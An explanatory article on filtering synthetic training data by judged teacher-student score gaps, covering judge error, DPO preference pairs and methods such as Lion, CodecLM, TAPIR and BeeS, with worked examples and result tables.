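# Selecting training data by judged teacher-student gaps, and how it can amplify the judge's errors

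## How a judged gap decides what a model is trained on

Synthetic training data is text that one language model writes and developers use to train another. Examples include answers to everyday questions, worked solutions to mathematics problems and records of software agents carrying out a task. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) describes such material as central to modern training. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, found that in most recipes for producing it, a model writes many answers and a filter then discards the poor ones. The filter usually discards most of the text, so it strongly affects what the next model learns.

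Filtering is easy when a problem has a known answer, because a program can compare the model's answer with it and record a 1 or a 0. Requests for advice or a short story have no answer key, so developers often have another language model score the responses.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Some filters use these scores to compare two models. The *student* is the model in training, and it learns to imitate or prefer the answers of the *teacher*, usually the stronger model. A *judge*, often the teacher itself with a different prompt, scores both models' answers.

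Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The student answers that it is fine with food. The teacher's answer warns that ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure drugs and strain the kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. The judge gives the teacher 9 out of 10 and the student 5. The *judged gap*, written G, is the teacher's score minus the student's, here 4. The developers have set a *threshold*, θ, of 3, so the example joins the *kept set*, the examples they will train on. If the student had scored 7, the gap would have been 2 and the developers would have dropped the example.

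Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodecLM*, used this scale and this threshold, with the teacher as judge. They ran the judge twice on each pair, with the order of the answers reversed, and averaged the scores, since a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, ranked their examples instead of cutting at a fixed number. Their judge rated worked solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as whether each step follows from the one before. They averaged five ratings and kept the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest gap on a given quality, out of 16,500. This is the same filter with a threshold that moves to suit the amount of data wanted. (The weaker answer in their pairs came from a third model and not from the student, but the gap works the same way.)

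### What a judged gap contains

Suppose a second prompt asks at what temperature water boils on top of Everest. The student answers in one line that it boils at about 70 °C because the air pressure is so low. The teacher gives the same figure, then adds four paragraphs on vapour pressure, the history of the Celsius scale and the trouble with cooking rice at altitude. The judge again gives the teacher 9 and the student 5, so the gap is 4 and the example passes, although developers who want short answers to short questions would have picked the student's.

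One equation covers both cases:

G = D + B + E

D is the *true gap*, the difference in quality by the standard the developers actually care about. Nobody observes it directly, which is why they need a judge at all. The remainder, G − D, is the *judge error*, and it has two parts. *Systematic error*, B, goes with some feature of the answers, such as length or style, and comes back wherever that feature does. *Random error*, E, differs unpredictably from one example to the next. Over the whole pool of examples, before any filtering, the accidents in the teacher's favour and those in the student's roughly cancel. Here is how the two prompts might break down, with invented numbers:

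| Prompt | Judged gap (G) | True gap (D) | Systematic error (B) | Random error (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everest | 4 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

The filter works on the first column of numbers alone, so it cannot tell the two examples apart.

Researchers have found both kinds of error. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models score the same answers fifty times each. The scores for one answer varied with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. The study was small (29 questions), and its judges are no longer current. The answers also averaged above 9, which left scores little room to vary, so the variation may be larger for middling answers. The figure also measures only part of E. A judge may misread an answer the same way all fifty times, and this still counts as random error if the misreading is unrelated to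 any general feature of answers.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured systematic error by giving five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, so the fair verdict was always a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, about zero for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favoured the shorter answer. Formatting mattered more. Four of the five judges preferred answers in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) to plain prose with the same content, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76. Length is a convenient example of B, but a given judge may overrate a different feature.

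### Copying an answer and preferring one

Developers can use a kept example in two ways, and a judging error does different damage in each.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the student trains to reproduce the teacher's answer. The scores only decide which answers go into the training set, so a judging error wrongly includes or excludes an example. How much harm a wrongly included example does depends on the teacher's answer. The Everest answer is correct but wordy, so the student picks up some wordiness. A fluent but false answer would be worse. In the rare cases where the student wins by more than the threshold, CodecLM puts the student's own answer into the training set.

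The other use of the gap needs both answers to a prompt. They form a *preference pair*, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe in which GPT-4o scores answers from several models. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. The judge therefore decides which answer the student should prefer, as well as whether the example is used at all. If it ranks the two answers in the wrong order, the student is trained to favour the worse one.

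The usual way to train on such pairs is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

−log σ( β × [ log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r)) ] )

Here π(c) and π(r) are the probabilities that the student assigns to the chosen and the rejected answer. The versions with a zero are the same probabilities under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the student from before this stage. The logistic function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the student may drift from the reference. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The formula doesn't include the size of the judged gap, so once a pair is in the kept set, a gap of 3.1 counts as much as a gap of 7.

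The steps vary in size, though. Rafailov and colleagues show that a pair gets more weight the more strongly the student, measured against the reference, still favours the rejected answer. This is meant to concentrate training on what the student has yet to learn. But if a mislabelled pair conflicts with the rest of the data, the student keeps ordering it against its label, so it would tend to gain weight as the correctly labelled pairs lose it.

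Geng and colleagues compared fine-tuning a model on answers with using the same kinds of answers as preference pairs for DPO. Their model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, initially wrote answers with an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings. Fine-tuning on three-section answers lowered the average to 4.4, and fine-tuning on two-section answers lowered it to 2.9. DPO with three sections chosen over two raised it to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. With two chosen over three, the average fell to 1.1, and with three sections in both answers it hardly changed (6.1). Fine-tuning mostly moved the model towards the answers it was copying, although it can also overshoot, as when nine-section answers produced an average of 24.6. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the two answers, and far past both.

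This was a toy setting, with one countable feature and the same difference in every pair. Real pairs differ in many ways, and some of those differences offset each other. Still, something similar happens in practice. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, deliberately widened their judged gaps by using the worst-scored answer as the rejected one. Their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), notes that their GPT judge tends to prefer longer answers, and that models often learn this preference during DPO along with the intended quality, and then write much longer answers. For ordinary chat, they dropped pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

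The judge was not the only source of that length. Developers can also make pairs without a judge, by having a large model write the chosen answer and a small one the rejected answer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pairs from one such combination of models train a student less well than pairs from several. These pairs avoid the judge's errors, but some are still wrong because the small model sometimes writes the better answer. In the Olmo 3 data, they also favoured longer answers just as strongly as the judged pairs did. In a fifth of them, the chosen answer was longer by at least 564 tokens, compared with 538 for the judged pairs. Large models write longer answers, so a student can become wordy even when the judge has no bias towards length.

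### The error in a difference of two scores

A simpler filter uses only the teacher's score. AlpaGasus, a method that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, filters on answer quality in this way. It keeps an answer for which the teacher scored 9 even when the student would also have scored 9. The gap filter drops that example because the student is assumed to have little to learn from it. But a gap contains the errors of both scores.

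Suppose each score has an independent random error with standard deviation s. The variance of the gap's error is the sum of the two variances, 2s², so its standard deviation is √2 × s, or about 1.41s. With Yagubyan's 0.6 points for s, this is about 0.85 points. A threshold of 3 points is about three and a half standard deviations from zero, so random variation between scoring runs would rarely be enough to push the gap between two equally good answers past it. If wide gaps are often wrong, the cause is more likely an error that repeated scoring would not reveal.

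An error common to both scores cancels out of the gap. If the judge is harsh on medical questions and takes two points off each answer, the gap stays the same. When each score's error has standard deviation s and the two errors have correlation r, the gap's error has standard deviation s × √(2(1 − r)), which is √2 × s at r = 0 and zero at r = 1. A judge that reads both answers together may well make positively correlated errors, which partly cancel. It may also mark one answer down because it looks thin next to the other, which would make r negative and the gap's error larger than √2 × s. DPO has a matching property. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the preferences between them unchanged.

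Systematic error follows the same arithmetic. B is the undeserved bonus on the teacher's answer minus the undeserved bonus on the student's. A bias toward longer answers therefore cancels when the two answers are equally long, but nearly all of it remains in the gap when the teacher writes four paragraphs and the student writes one line.

Whether an error of 0.85 points is large depends on how much the true gaps themselves vary. *Reliability* expresses this as the share of the variation in judged gaps that comes from true gaps, so that 1 means no error and 0 means nothing but error. Psychologists have long worried about it, because they often subtract one test score from another. For two scores with equal spread and independent errors, *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the formula

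reliability of the gap = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ − 2c) / (2 − 2c)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores and c is the correlation between them. With reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, the gap has a reliability of 0.6. With a correlation of 0.7, it drops to 0.33. *The reliability paradox* attributes the loss only partly to the doubled error. The larger cause is that subtraction also removes real variation that the two scores share. Teacher and student scores will usually share some, because a hard prompt lowers both. But the loss is not inevitable. A pool in which the teacher is sometimes far better and sometimes no better at all has widely varying true gaps, and a difference of scores can then be quite reliable.

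### More judge error, or less?

The filter kept both the ibuprofen example and the Everest one. Across thousands of prompts, a filter on wide gaps can leave a training set with more judge error than the pool it came from, or with less, depending on what one counts.

One measure is *overstatement*, the average judged gap of the kept set minus its average true gap. It is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme when repeated. Overstatement can occur even when every label is correct. In the ibuprofen example, the judged gap was 4 and the true gap was 3, but the teacher's answer was still much better.

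The Everest case is a *wrong-sign example*, a kept example in which the judge preferred the worse answer. The relevant measure here is the share of kept examples that are wrong-sign. In DPO, each wrong-sign example has a reversed label.

The kept set can also have a *shared tilt*, meaning that as a whole it leans towards whatever the judge overrates. The student learns this tilt because it is consistent across examples, whereas accidental errors vary in direction and teach it little. If the judge overrates length, the student becomes wordy. If it overrates confidence or agreement with the user, the tilt may reach the student's *learned values*, the stable priorities a trained model shows in its behaviour, such as candour, caution or deference. A kept set can tilt heavily even with hardly any wrong-sign examples, if the teacher's answers are nearly always both better and more confident than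 the student's.

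## The case for training where the teacher wins by most

Developers who select examples with wide teacher-student gaps are mainly trying to avoid waste. Every teacher answer costs money, and so does every example the student trains on. If the student already answers a prompt as well as the teacher, training on the teacher's answer changes little, so a fixed budget should go to prompts where the student falls short.

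### Room for improvement

Suppose the teacher beats the student by 4 points on three prompts out of ten and matches it on the other seven. The average gap is 1.2 points, and all of it comes from the three. Training on the other seven can lower the average gap only if what the student learns there carries over to the three.

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023) made the argument more formal in *Lion*. They aimed to minimise the average gap over all prompts. They called prompts with wide gaps "hard" and pointed out that the average gap on hard prompts is an upper bound on the average over all prompts (4 against 1.2 in the example). If training lowers the bound, the overall average has to stay below it. But the bound only holds for the prompts that are currently hard. Once the student has mastered some of them, others take their place, so the developers have to keep looking for new hard prompts.

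*DeltaPrompts* (2026), a more recent paper on small models that read charts and documents, argues that a prompt is worth training on only if it exposes a gap between the teacher and the student. For up to 69% of the prompts in standard datasets for such models, the two produced the same spread of answers. Training on those prompts soon stopped helping, however many there were, while prompts with a gap kept improving the student.

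The argument is about the true gap, D, which can differ from the judged gap. On the Everest prompt, the judged gap was 4, although the student had nothing to gain from the teacher's four paragraphs. *DeltaPrompts* avoids this problem by comparing the two models' answers directly, which works when questions have short, definite answers. But the methods that made gap filtering popular in 2023 and 2024 dealt with open-ended requests and relied on a judge.

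### A loop that searches for hard prompts

Lion, the method of Jiang and colleagues, trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was the teacher, scored answers as the "referee" and generated new prompts. Lion started from the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public dataset, and ran a three-stage loop.

In the imitation stage, the student trained on the teacher's answers. In the discrimination stage, both models answered every prompt collected so far, and the referee scored each pair of answers from 1 to 10, once in each order. The researchers averaged the results and counted a prompt as hard if the teacher's score was at least 1.0 higher than the student's. In the generation stage, ChatGPT wrote 6,000 new prompts. Half imitated hard prompts in subject and type of task. The rest imitated easy ones, to preserve variety and keep the student from losing abilities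 it already had. Three rounds brought the total to 70,000 examples, at a cost of nearly $900.

So the gap in Lion affects which answers the student copies only indirectly, by determining what the next prompts will resemble. Nobody scores the teacher's answers to those prompts before the student trains on them. If the referee misjudged the Everest prompt, the generator would write more short factual questions like it, and the teacher would presumably answer those at length too.

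With GPT-4 as the judge, the 13-billion-parameter student got 98% of ChatGPT's score on 80 open-ended questions. On AGIEval, a set of multiple-choice questions from university entrance and law exams, the same student got 34.2% right and ChatGPT got 47.2%. The tasks differ, so the results don't conflict. But a loop that searches for judged gaps would find few left in a student like this, even though it was far behind its teacher on the exams.

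### Where to set the threshold

Jiang and colleagues trained their smaller student with five thresholds. BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, has an answer key, as does AGIEval.

| Threshold | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions (% of ChatGPT's score, judged by GPT-4) | 89.58 | 92.16 | 93.81 | 94.09 | 92.23 |
| AGIEval (% correct) | 22.4 | 23.5 | 26.3 | 25.7 | 24.6 |
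| BIG-Bench Hard (% correct) | 26.5 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.3 |

Scores on both tests with answer keys peaked at 1.0. The GPT-4 scores peaked at 1.5, but the margin was too small to be meaningful with 80 questions.

The gain from raising the threshold from 0 to 1.0 is substantial, but 0 is an odd baseline because it counts every prompt as hard unless the referee scored the student's answer higher. With the usual half-and-half mix, half of the new prompts would then be modeled on prompts where the student had already beaten the teacher. Picking prompts at random would probably have worked better, so the table likely exaggerates the filter's benefit.

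The fall from a threshold of 1.0 to 2.0 is much smaller, at 1.7 points on AGIEval and 0.7 on BIG-Bench Hard. The tests have 2,546 and 5,511 questions, so the difference between two models has a standard error of very roughly 1.2 and 0.9 points. Those figures exclude random variation between training runs, so the decline may not be real.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline at high thresholds, if there is one, to lost diversity, because fewer prompts pass a higher threshold and the new prompts then imitate a narrower set. This is plausible, but they didn't hold diversity fixed while raising the threshold, and judge error could produce the same curve. Raising the threshold would at first remove prompts with nothing to teach, and the student would improve. Beyond some point, the remaining gaps might increasingly reflect the judge's bias toward long answers, and the student would get worse.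 The widest gaps may also belong to problems that a model of this size can't learn to solve. Raising the threshold changes all of these at once, so separating them would have required an equally varied set of prompts at every threshold, or people to regrade a sample from each. Jiang's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeats the table and the explanation without a further test.

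*Distilling Instruction-following Abilities of Large Language Models with Task-aware Curriculum Planning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold at 2 on the same ten-point scale. Its method, TAPIR, first trains the student on a whole dataset, then has ChatGPT score the student's answers against the teacher's. TAPIR keeps the prompts whose difficulty is above the threshold. The printed formula defines difficulty as the student's score minus the teacher's, which would select prompts where the student wins. The appendix and the purpose of the method make it clear that the intended formula is the teacher's score minus the student's, which is G.

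They gave two reasons for choosing a threshold of 2. Most gaps were zero because the student had already learned to fit the data, so a threshold of 3 would have left few examples and little variety. A gap below 2 might only reflect the order in which the judge saw the answers, though they averaged the scores over both orders, as Lion did, which should cancel most of this bias. Both reasons come from the scores, not from training students with other thresholds.

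The CodecLM filter of Wang and colleagues is the strictest of the three, with a threshold of 3. They chose that value by trying several on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. This finds the threshold whose students the judge rates highest, which may not be the threshold that produces the best students.

Formally, the rule is |G| > θ, so it also admits the student's own answer when the student wins by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues say this exception is meant to preserve behaviour that was already good. If the judge had scored short answers higher, the student's one-line Everest answer might have entered the training set this way. The teacher rewrites prompts with gaps of 3 or less to be more demanding, and they go through the filter again. There are at most four passes, and more than 70% of the final data came from the first.

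The three methods used thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, but their judges had almost identical instructions. Each was told to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail from 1 to 10, so a more detailed answer was supposed to score higher whether or not the user needed the detail. In all three methods, the judge was also the model that had written the teacher's answers, and judges can score their own writing too highly.

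### How much the filter itself adds

All three methods produced students that beat competing models at the time. But each combines the filter with other changes, such as new prompts or rewritten answers, so the overall results don't show what the filter contributed.

Lion comes closest to testing the argument itself. Jiang and colleagues varied the mix of new prompts from all easy to all hard:

| Hard to easy | Open questions (judged by GPT-4) | AGIEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
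|---|---|---|---|
| All hard | 89.60 | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| 2 to 1 | 92.95 | 25.7 | 33.1 |
| 1 to 1 | 93.81 | 26.3 | 32.0 |
| 1 to 2 | 91.77 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| All easy | 90.02 | 22.1 | 24.3 |

Training on hard prompts improved reasoning much more than training on easy ones, with a difference of 6.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard, but the two did equally well on open questions. An even mix of hard and easy prompts beat hard prompts alone on every test, so training only on the student's weaknesses was a mistake, even when weakness was measured as this method measures it.

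The gain in reasoning may also come from the mix of topics. The prompts that Lion's referee marked as hard were disproportionately about mathematics and programming, so a developer who simply added more of both might get some of the same benefit without using a judge. After filtering, Yue and colleagues explicitly reset the mix of topics so that mathematics, reasoning and code made up half of it.

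TAPIR's result looks the most striking. Its filter kept 11,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and a student trained on these alone did better than one trained on all of them. The first student scored 6.23 against 5.07 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, and won 4.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 2.3%. But TAPIR has no comparison with a student trained on 11,000 examples picked at random. Yue and colleagues cite several studies in which a small, selected part of Alpaca beat the whole by a wide margin, so TAPIR's gain is weak evidence for its particular filter. The two students may also have learned from different answers. Alpaca's original answers came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and TAPIR had ChatGPT answer the prompts again. If the student trained on all 52,000 examples learned from the original answers, part of the difference is due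 to a better teacher.

Wang and colleagues measured the filter's effect separately for CodecLM. They added the parts of the method one at a time and counted how often ChatGPT judged the student at least as good as the teacher. This happened in 77.52% of cases without the filter and 79.82% with it.

The test set had 218 prompts. The percentages correspond exactly to 169 and 174 of them, so the filter improved the result on a net five prompts. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

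√(0.775 × 0.225 / 218 + 0.798 × 0.202 / 218) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 points, compared with a gain of 2.3. The two students answered the same prompts, so the true error is probably smaller. But take the most favourable case, in which the filter rescued five prompts and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would still go the same way once in sixteen tries (p ≈ 0.06). The gain could easily be luck.

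Even a solid gain on this test would be hard to interpret, because the test's judge had practically the same instructions as the filter's judge, including the one about detail. A filter that selects detailed answers would raise scores on a test that rewards detail. The complete method also beat its rivals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that doesn't depend on the judge's preferences (42.7% against 37.9% for the best rival). But Wang and colleagues did not report an MMLU score with only the filter removed.

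### Judged gaps against cheaper signals

Researchers don't need a judge to find the prompts that a student struggles with. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, compared several rules for finding such prompts on four tasks: school mathematics, competition mathematics, logic problems and the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. The students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the main teacher was GPT-4o. In each round, a rule picked 1,000 prompts, the teacher wrote and answered a new question modelled on each, and the researchers retrained the student on all the new questions so far.

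The best rule overall used no judge. The student answers a prompt, and the rule computes

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenⱼ)

where n is the length of the answer in tokens and p is the probability that the student gave to each token as it wrote it. A high loss means that the student was unsure of its own answer. The rule picks the prompts with the highest loss. It can miss a confident mistake, but it needs neither a teacher's answer nor a score.

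Picking prompts that a judge marked as hard helped somewhat, but less. Lion's even mix of hard and easy prompts was barely better than picking at random. Random selection needed 1.3 to 2 times as much data to match the best rule, depending on the task, so choosing prompts well was worthwhile. But judging was an expensive way to choose them, because the teacher must answer every candidate prompt and then grade two answers before it writes any training data. Kessler and colleagues concluded that the money would be better spent on more examples.

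One of their results bears on why judged gaps did poorly. One rule picked prompts where the student's answer got a low score from a reward model, a smaller model trained to rate answers. On the Game of 24, this rule did worse than random choice, and the researchers blame the reward model's bias toward longer answers. The rule didn't measure a gap, since it scored only the student's answer, but it is a clear case of a scorer's systematic error making selection worse than no selection.

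The other result counts against the argument from room for improvement. Kessler and colleagues also tried selecting the prompts that the student had answered wrongly according to the answer key, without using a judge. This matched the best rule on competition mathematics and the Game of 24, and did at least as well on the logic problems, but it did far worse than random choice on school mathematics. Knowing exactly where the student fails therefore does not guarantee a better training set, and judged gaps may perform poorly partly for reasons unrelated to judge error.

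They also checked whether the new questions had similar losses to the prompts that inspired them. The link was weak for single prompts, as one with a high loss often led to a question with an ordinary loss. But sets of prompts with a high median loss produced sets of questions that also had a high median loss. If judging errors behave in the same way, a loop like Lion's would dilute an accidental misjudgement of one prompt, but a judge's preference that affected the whole selection would carry over to the new prompts.

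These experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the teacher's answer is worse than the student's. Such cases must have been rare, because GPT-4o solved more than 90% of the problems in three of the tasks, and a program checked the new solutions for the Game of 24. With requests for advice or explanation, the teacher can be fluent and wrong. If the judge mistakenly preferred the teacher's answer, training on it would push the student towards a worse answer.

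### What has followed since 2024

Much of the recent work on teachers and students uses *on-policy distillation*. The student writes an answer, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. No judge has to compare two finished answers, but developers still have to choose the prompts.

Selection methods still look for gaps after the change. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), a useful prompt must show a gap that the student can learn to close, and the teacher's guidance on that prompt must be reliable. Most of the methods it describes estimate the gap from how often each model succeeds. For example, Transfer-Stratified OPD skips prompts unless the teacher appears to have an advantage on them, and PACED favours problems that the student sometimes solves. Success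 rates are available only where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code.

Judged gaps remain in use for preference pairs, as in the 2026 method of Lee and colleagues and in the training of Olmo 3.

The gap can also be computed from the teacher's probabilities, which requires no judge or answer key. *DiffGate* (2026) tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher. On mathematics problems, the average disagreement per token was almost the same for right and wrong answers, and the largest disagreements often fell on ordinary words or variable names rather than on the step where the reasoning failed. Total disagreement looked more informative, but it grows with answer length, which was itself a clue to whether the answer was right, so the problem of length remained even without a judge.

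It is also unclear how much careful selection helps in this setting. *Beyond Prompt Count* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that targeted ways of choosing prompts did not consistently beat choosing them at random. Very few prompts were sometimes enough. Four from one mathematics dataset did as well as 3,840 from another. Lack of variety may matter less here than in Lion, because the student writes new answers to the same prompt throughout training and gets feedback on each.

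The same experiments do support one premise of gap filtering: a prompt's value depends on both the teacher and the student. With a teacher specialised in mathematics, a student scored 46.5% on mathematics tests after training on mathematics prompts and 30.9% after training on code prompts. With a teacher specialised in code, mathematics prompts gave 24.8% on the same tests and code prompts gave 34.1%. Developers therefore can't label a prompt as useful for every pair of models. But *Beyond Prompt Count* also suggests that recognising this dependence is easier than using it to select prompts better than chance.

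Other researchers choose answers that suit the student, which can conflict with choosing answers where the gap is wide. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) has the teacher write several solutions and keeps the one that the student finds most probable. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* selects among correct answers by estimating how hard each would be for the student to learn. This improved results across 30 teachers and 6 students, and the strongest teacher's answer was not always the best one to learn from. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared ways of picking a teacher from a sample of 200 solutions. Using a language model's quality scores led to weaker students than using a measure that took the student into account.

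When the teacher scores high and the student scores low, the student may lack a fact it could easily learn, such as the effect of ibuprofen on blood-pressure drugs, or the teacher's reasoning may be too hard for it to learn. G is the same in both cases. This objection has limits, because a much stronger teacher does not always hurt the student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the benefits of a stronger teacher can outweigh the difficulty of imitating it, largely because such a teacher yields more usable training data. It recommends first checking that training on a teacher's answers helps at all, then preferring the better teacher where teachers differ substantially. This advice is about choosing a teacher and does not settle whether the student should copy the answers on which that teacher wins by most.

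## The case that a large gap is a more reliable gap

Another defence of the filter is that the verdicts it keeps are more trustworthy, because the judge would have to make a bigger mistake to reverse a larger gap. If so, a high threshold makes the data cleaner, and developers would want one even if the student had the same amount to learn from every prompt.

Almost all the evidence comes from preference pairs. The judge is usually a reward model, and the two answers often come from the same model rather than from a teacher and a student. Researchers call the gap between the two scores a *margin*.

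### How noise reverses a gap

A kept example is wrong-sign only if the judge's error is larger than the judged gap. That takes an error of just over 0.5 points when the judged gap is 0.5, and more than 4 points when it is 4. If the only error were the 0.85 points of variation between scoring runs, and it followed a bell curve, the judge would score the teacher's answer at least half a point above an equally good student answer 28% of the time, and at least 3 points above it about 0.02% of the time.

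Those percentages describe the pool before filtering. Filtering for wide gaps also tends to keep examples with large errors, so the share of wrong-sign examples in the kept set must be calculated separately.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a model still ranks two answers correctly if its error in estimating the gap between them is no larger than the true gap. In a test with artificial data, they spread the true scores more evenly, so that no two answers were nearly tied, but kept the answers in the same order. Models then learned the order better, especially from few examples. These results are a good reason to want pairs that really differ, but they support filtering on judged gaps only to the extent that judged gaps track the true ones.

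Reversals matter a lot in DPO because its formula ignores the size of the gap. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, illustrate this with four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The first image is clearly the best and the order of the other three could be noise, yet DPO treats all six pairs as equally strong preferences.

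Chen and colleagues tested this on a text-to-image model. For each prompt, the model made four images and a reward model scored them. Training on the pair with the largest gap gave the fastest progress and the best final result. Training on all six pairs came second, and training on the pair with the smallest gap came last. However, Chen and colleagues assumed that the reward model agreed with human preferences, so the test gives little evidence about what happens when it doesn't. The gaps were also moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of four are only about two standard deviations apart on average.

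Their own method did better still without discarding any images. It weights each image by how far its score is from the group average, so near-ties have little influence. A small gap may therefore justify a low weight, but not necessarily exclusion.

### Shrinkage and inflation

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, worked out a theory of why noisy labels weaken training and why selecting large margins might repair it. They assume that an answer's quality is a weighted sum of its features. Training tries to recover the true weights, ω\*, from labelled pairs. For a pair whose features differ by Δφ, the true gap is

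D = ω\* · Δφ

and the labeller prefers the better answer with probability σ(D + ζ), where σ is the logistic function and ζ is an error unrelated to the features. In the terms used so far, ζ is random error, E.

Without error, training recovers ω\*. With error, the fitted weights are too small, which Deng and colleagues call *parameter shrinkage*. This happens because σ flattens as it approaches 1. When the probability of preferring the better answer is already high, an error in that answer's favour raises it much less than an equal error against the answer lowers it. The average preference therefore ends up closer to 50:50 than it should be, and training fits a smaller gap to match. If the error were enormous, the labels would be coin tosses and the best-fitting weights would all be zero.

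*Parameter inflation* is the opposite effect, and it comes from selection. Deng and colleagues say it occurs because noise rarely reverses pairs with large judged margins, and because the errors in the kept pairs tend to be positive, which exaggerates the preference. They acknowledge that the filter selects for favourable errors, but consider this useful because it offsets the shrinkage.

A small example shows how far the offset can go. Suppose the true gap is 2 in every pair and the error is −2, 0 or +2 with equal probability. The judged gap is then 0, 2 or 4, and training fits the gap that matches the average preference in the kept pairs:

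| Pairs kept | Average preference for the better answer | Fitted gap (true gap is 2) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| Judged gap above 1 | 0.93 | 2.6 |
| Judged gap above 3 | 0.98 | 4.0 |

The low threshold turns an underestimate into an overestimate with a slightly smaller error. The high threshold produces a fitted gap twice the true one. Selection helps when noise has shrunk the weights a lot and the threshold removes only the worst cases. With a more accurate judge, there is little shrinkage to offset. For example, if the errors were −0.5, 0 and +0.5, training on all pairs would fit a gap of 1.94, and any threshold that removed the lower values would make the fitted gap too large.

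It is also unclear how much the shrinkage matters. If all the weights shrink by the same proportion, the model still ranks every pair of answers in the same order, just less decisively. Training for longer or lowering β in DPO would also make it more decisive, without discarding data.

The more serious limit is the assumption that the judge's error is unrelated to the answers' features. A judge that overrates length violates this assumption and adds to the weight on length. Scaling all the weights together doesn't remove that addition, and if selection inflates the weights, it inflates the weight on length too.

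In practice, overshooting can be worse than in the table, because DPO labels one answer as chosen instead of using a probability. When no kept pair contradicts another, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so there is no finite best fit. Deng and colleagues say early stopping or some other restraint is therefore indispensable.

They ran into the problem themselves when they trained two chat models on the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the widest margins. They trained for two epochs (passes through the data) with β at 0.01, a tenth of its usual value in their experiments. The models answered most questions normally but sometimes produced garbled or repeated text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In one model, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected answers from −600 to −4,600. DPO had widened the difference between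 them, as intended, but had also made both much less likely. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one epoch prevented the problem.

### Training on a tenth of the data

BeeS, the method Deng and colleagues built on this theory, combines margins from at least two scorers. One is an outside reward model, and the other is a small language model that the researchers first train with DPO on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs. They then measure how much this training raised the probability of each answer in a pair, and the second margin is the difference between the two increases.

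BeeS converts each margin into a rough probability, p, that the label is right, and combines two of them with

p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

If both scorers give 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the result is 0.5, so the pair drops far down the ranking despite its wide gap under one scorer.

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs with answers from many models, and a variant in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote all of the answers. Deng and colleagues kept 6,000 pairs, about 10%, and trained the base and the chat version of Llama-3-8B. The table shows *length-controlled* win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which correct for the judge's preference for longer answers:

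| Data and student | Random 10% | Widest margins, one reward model | BeeS 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, base | 12.3 | 16.6 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback, chat | 22.7 | 26.3 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama's answers, base | 11.6 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
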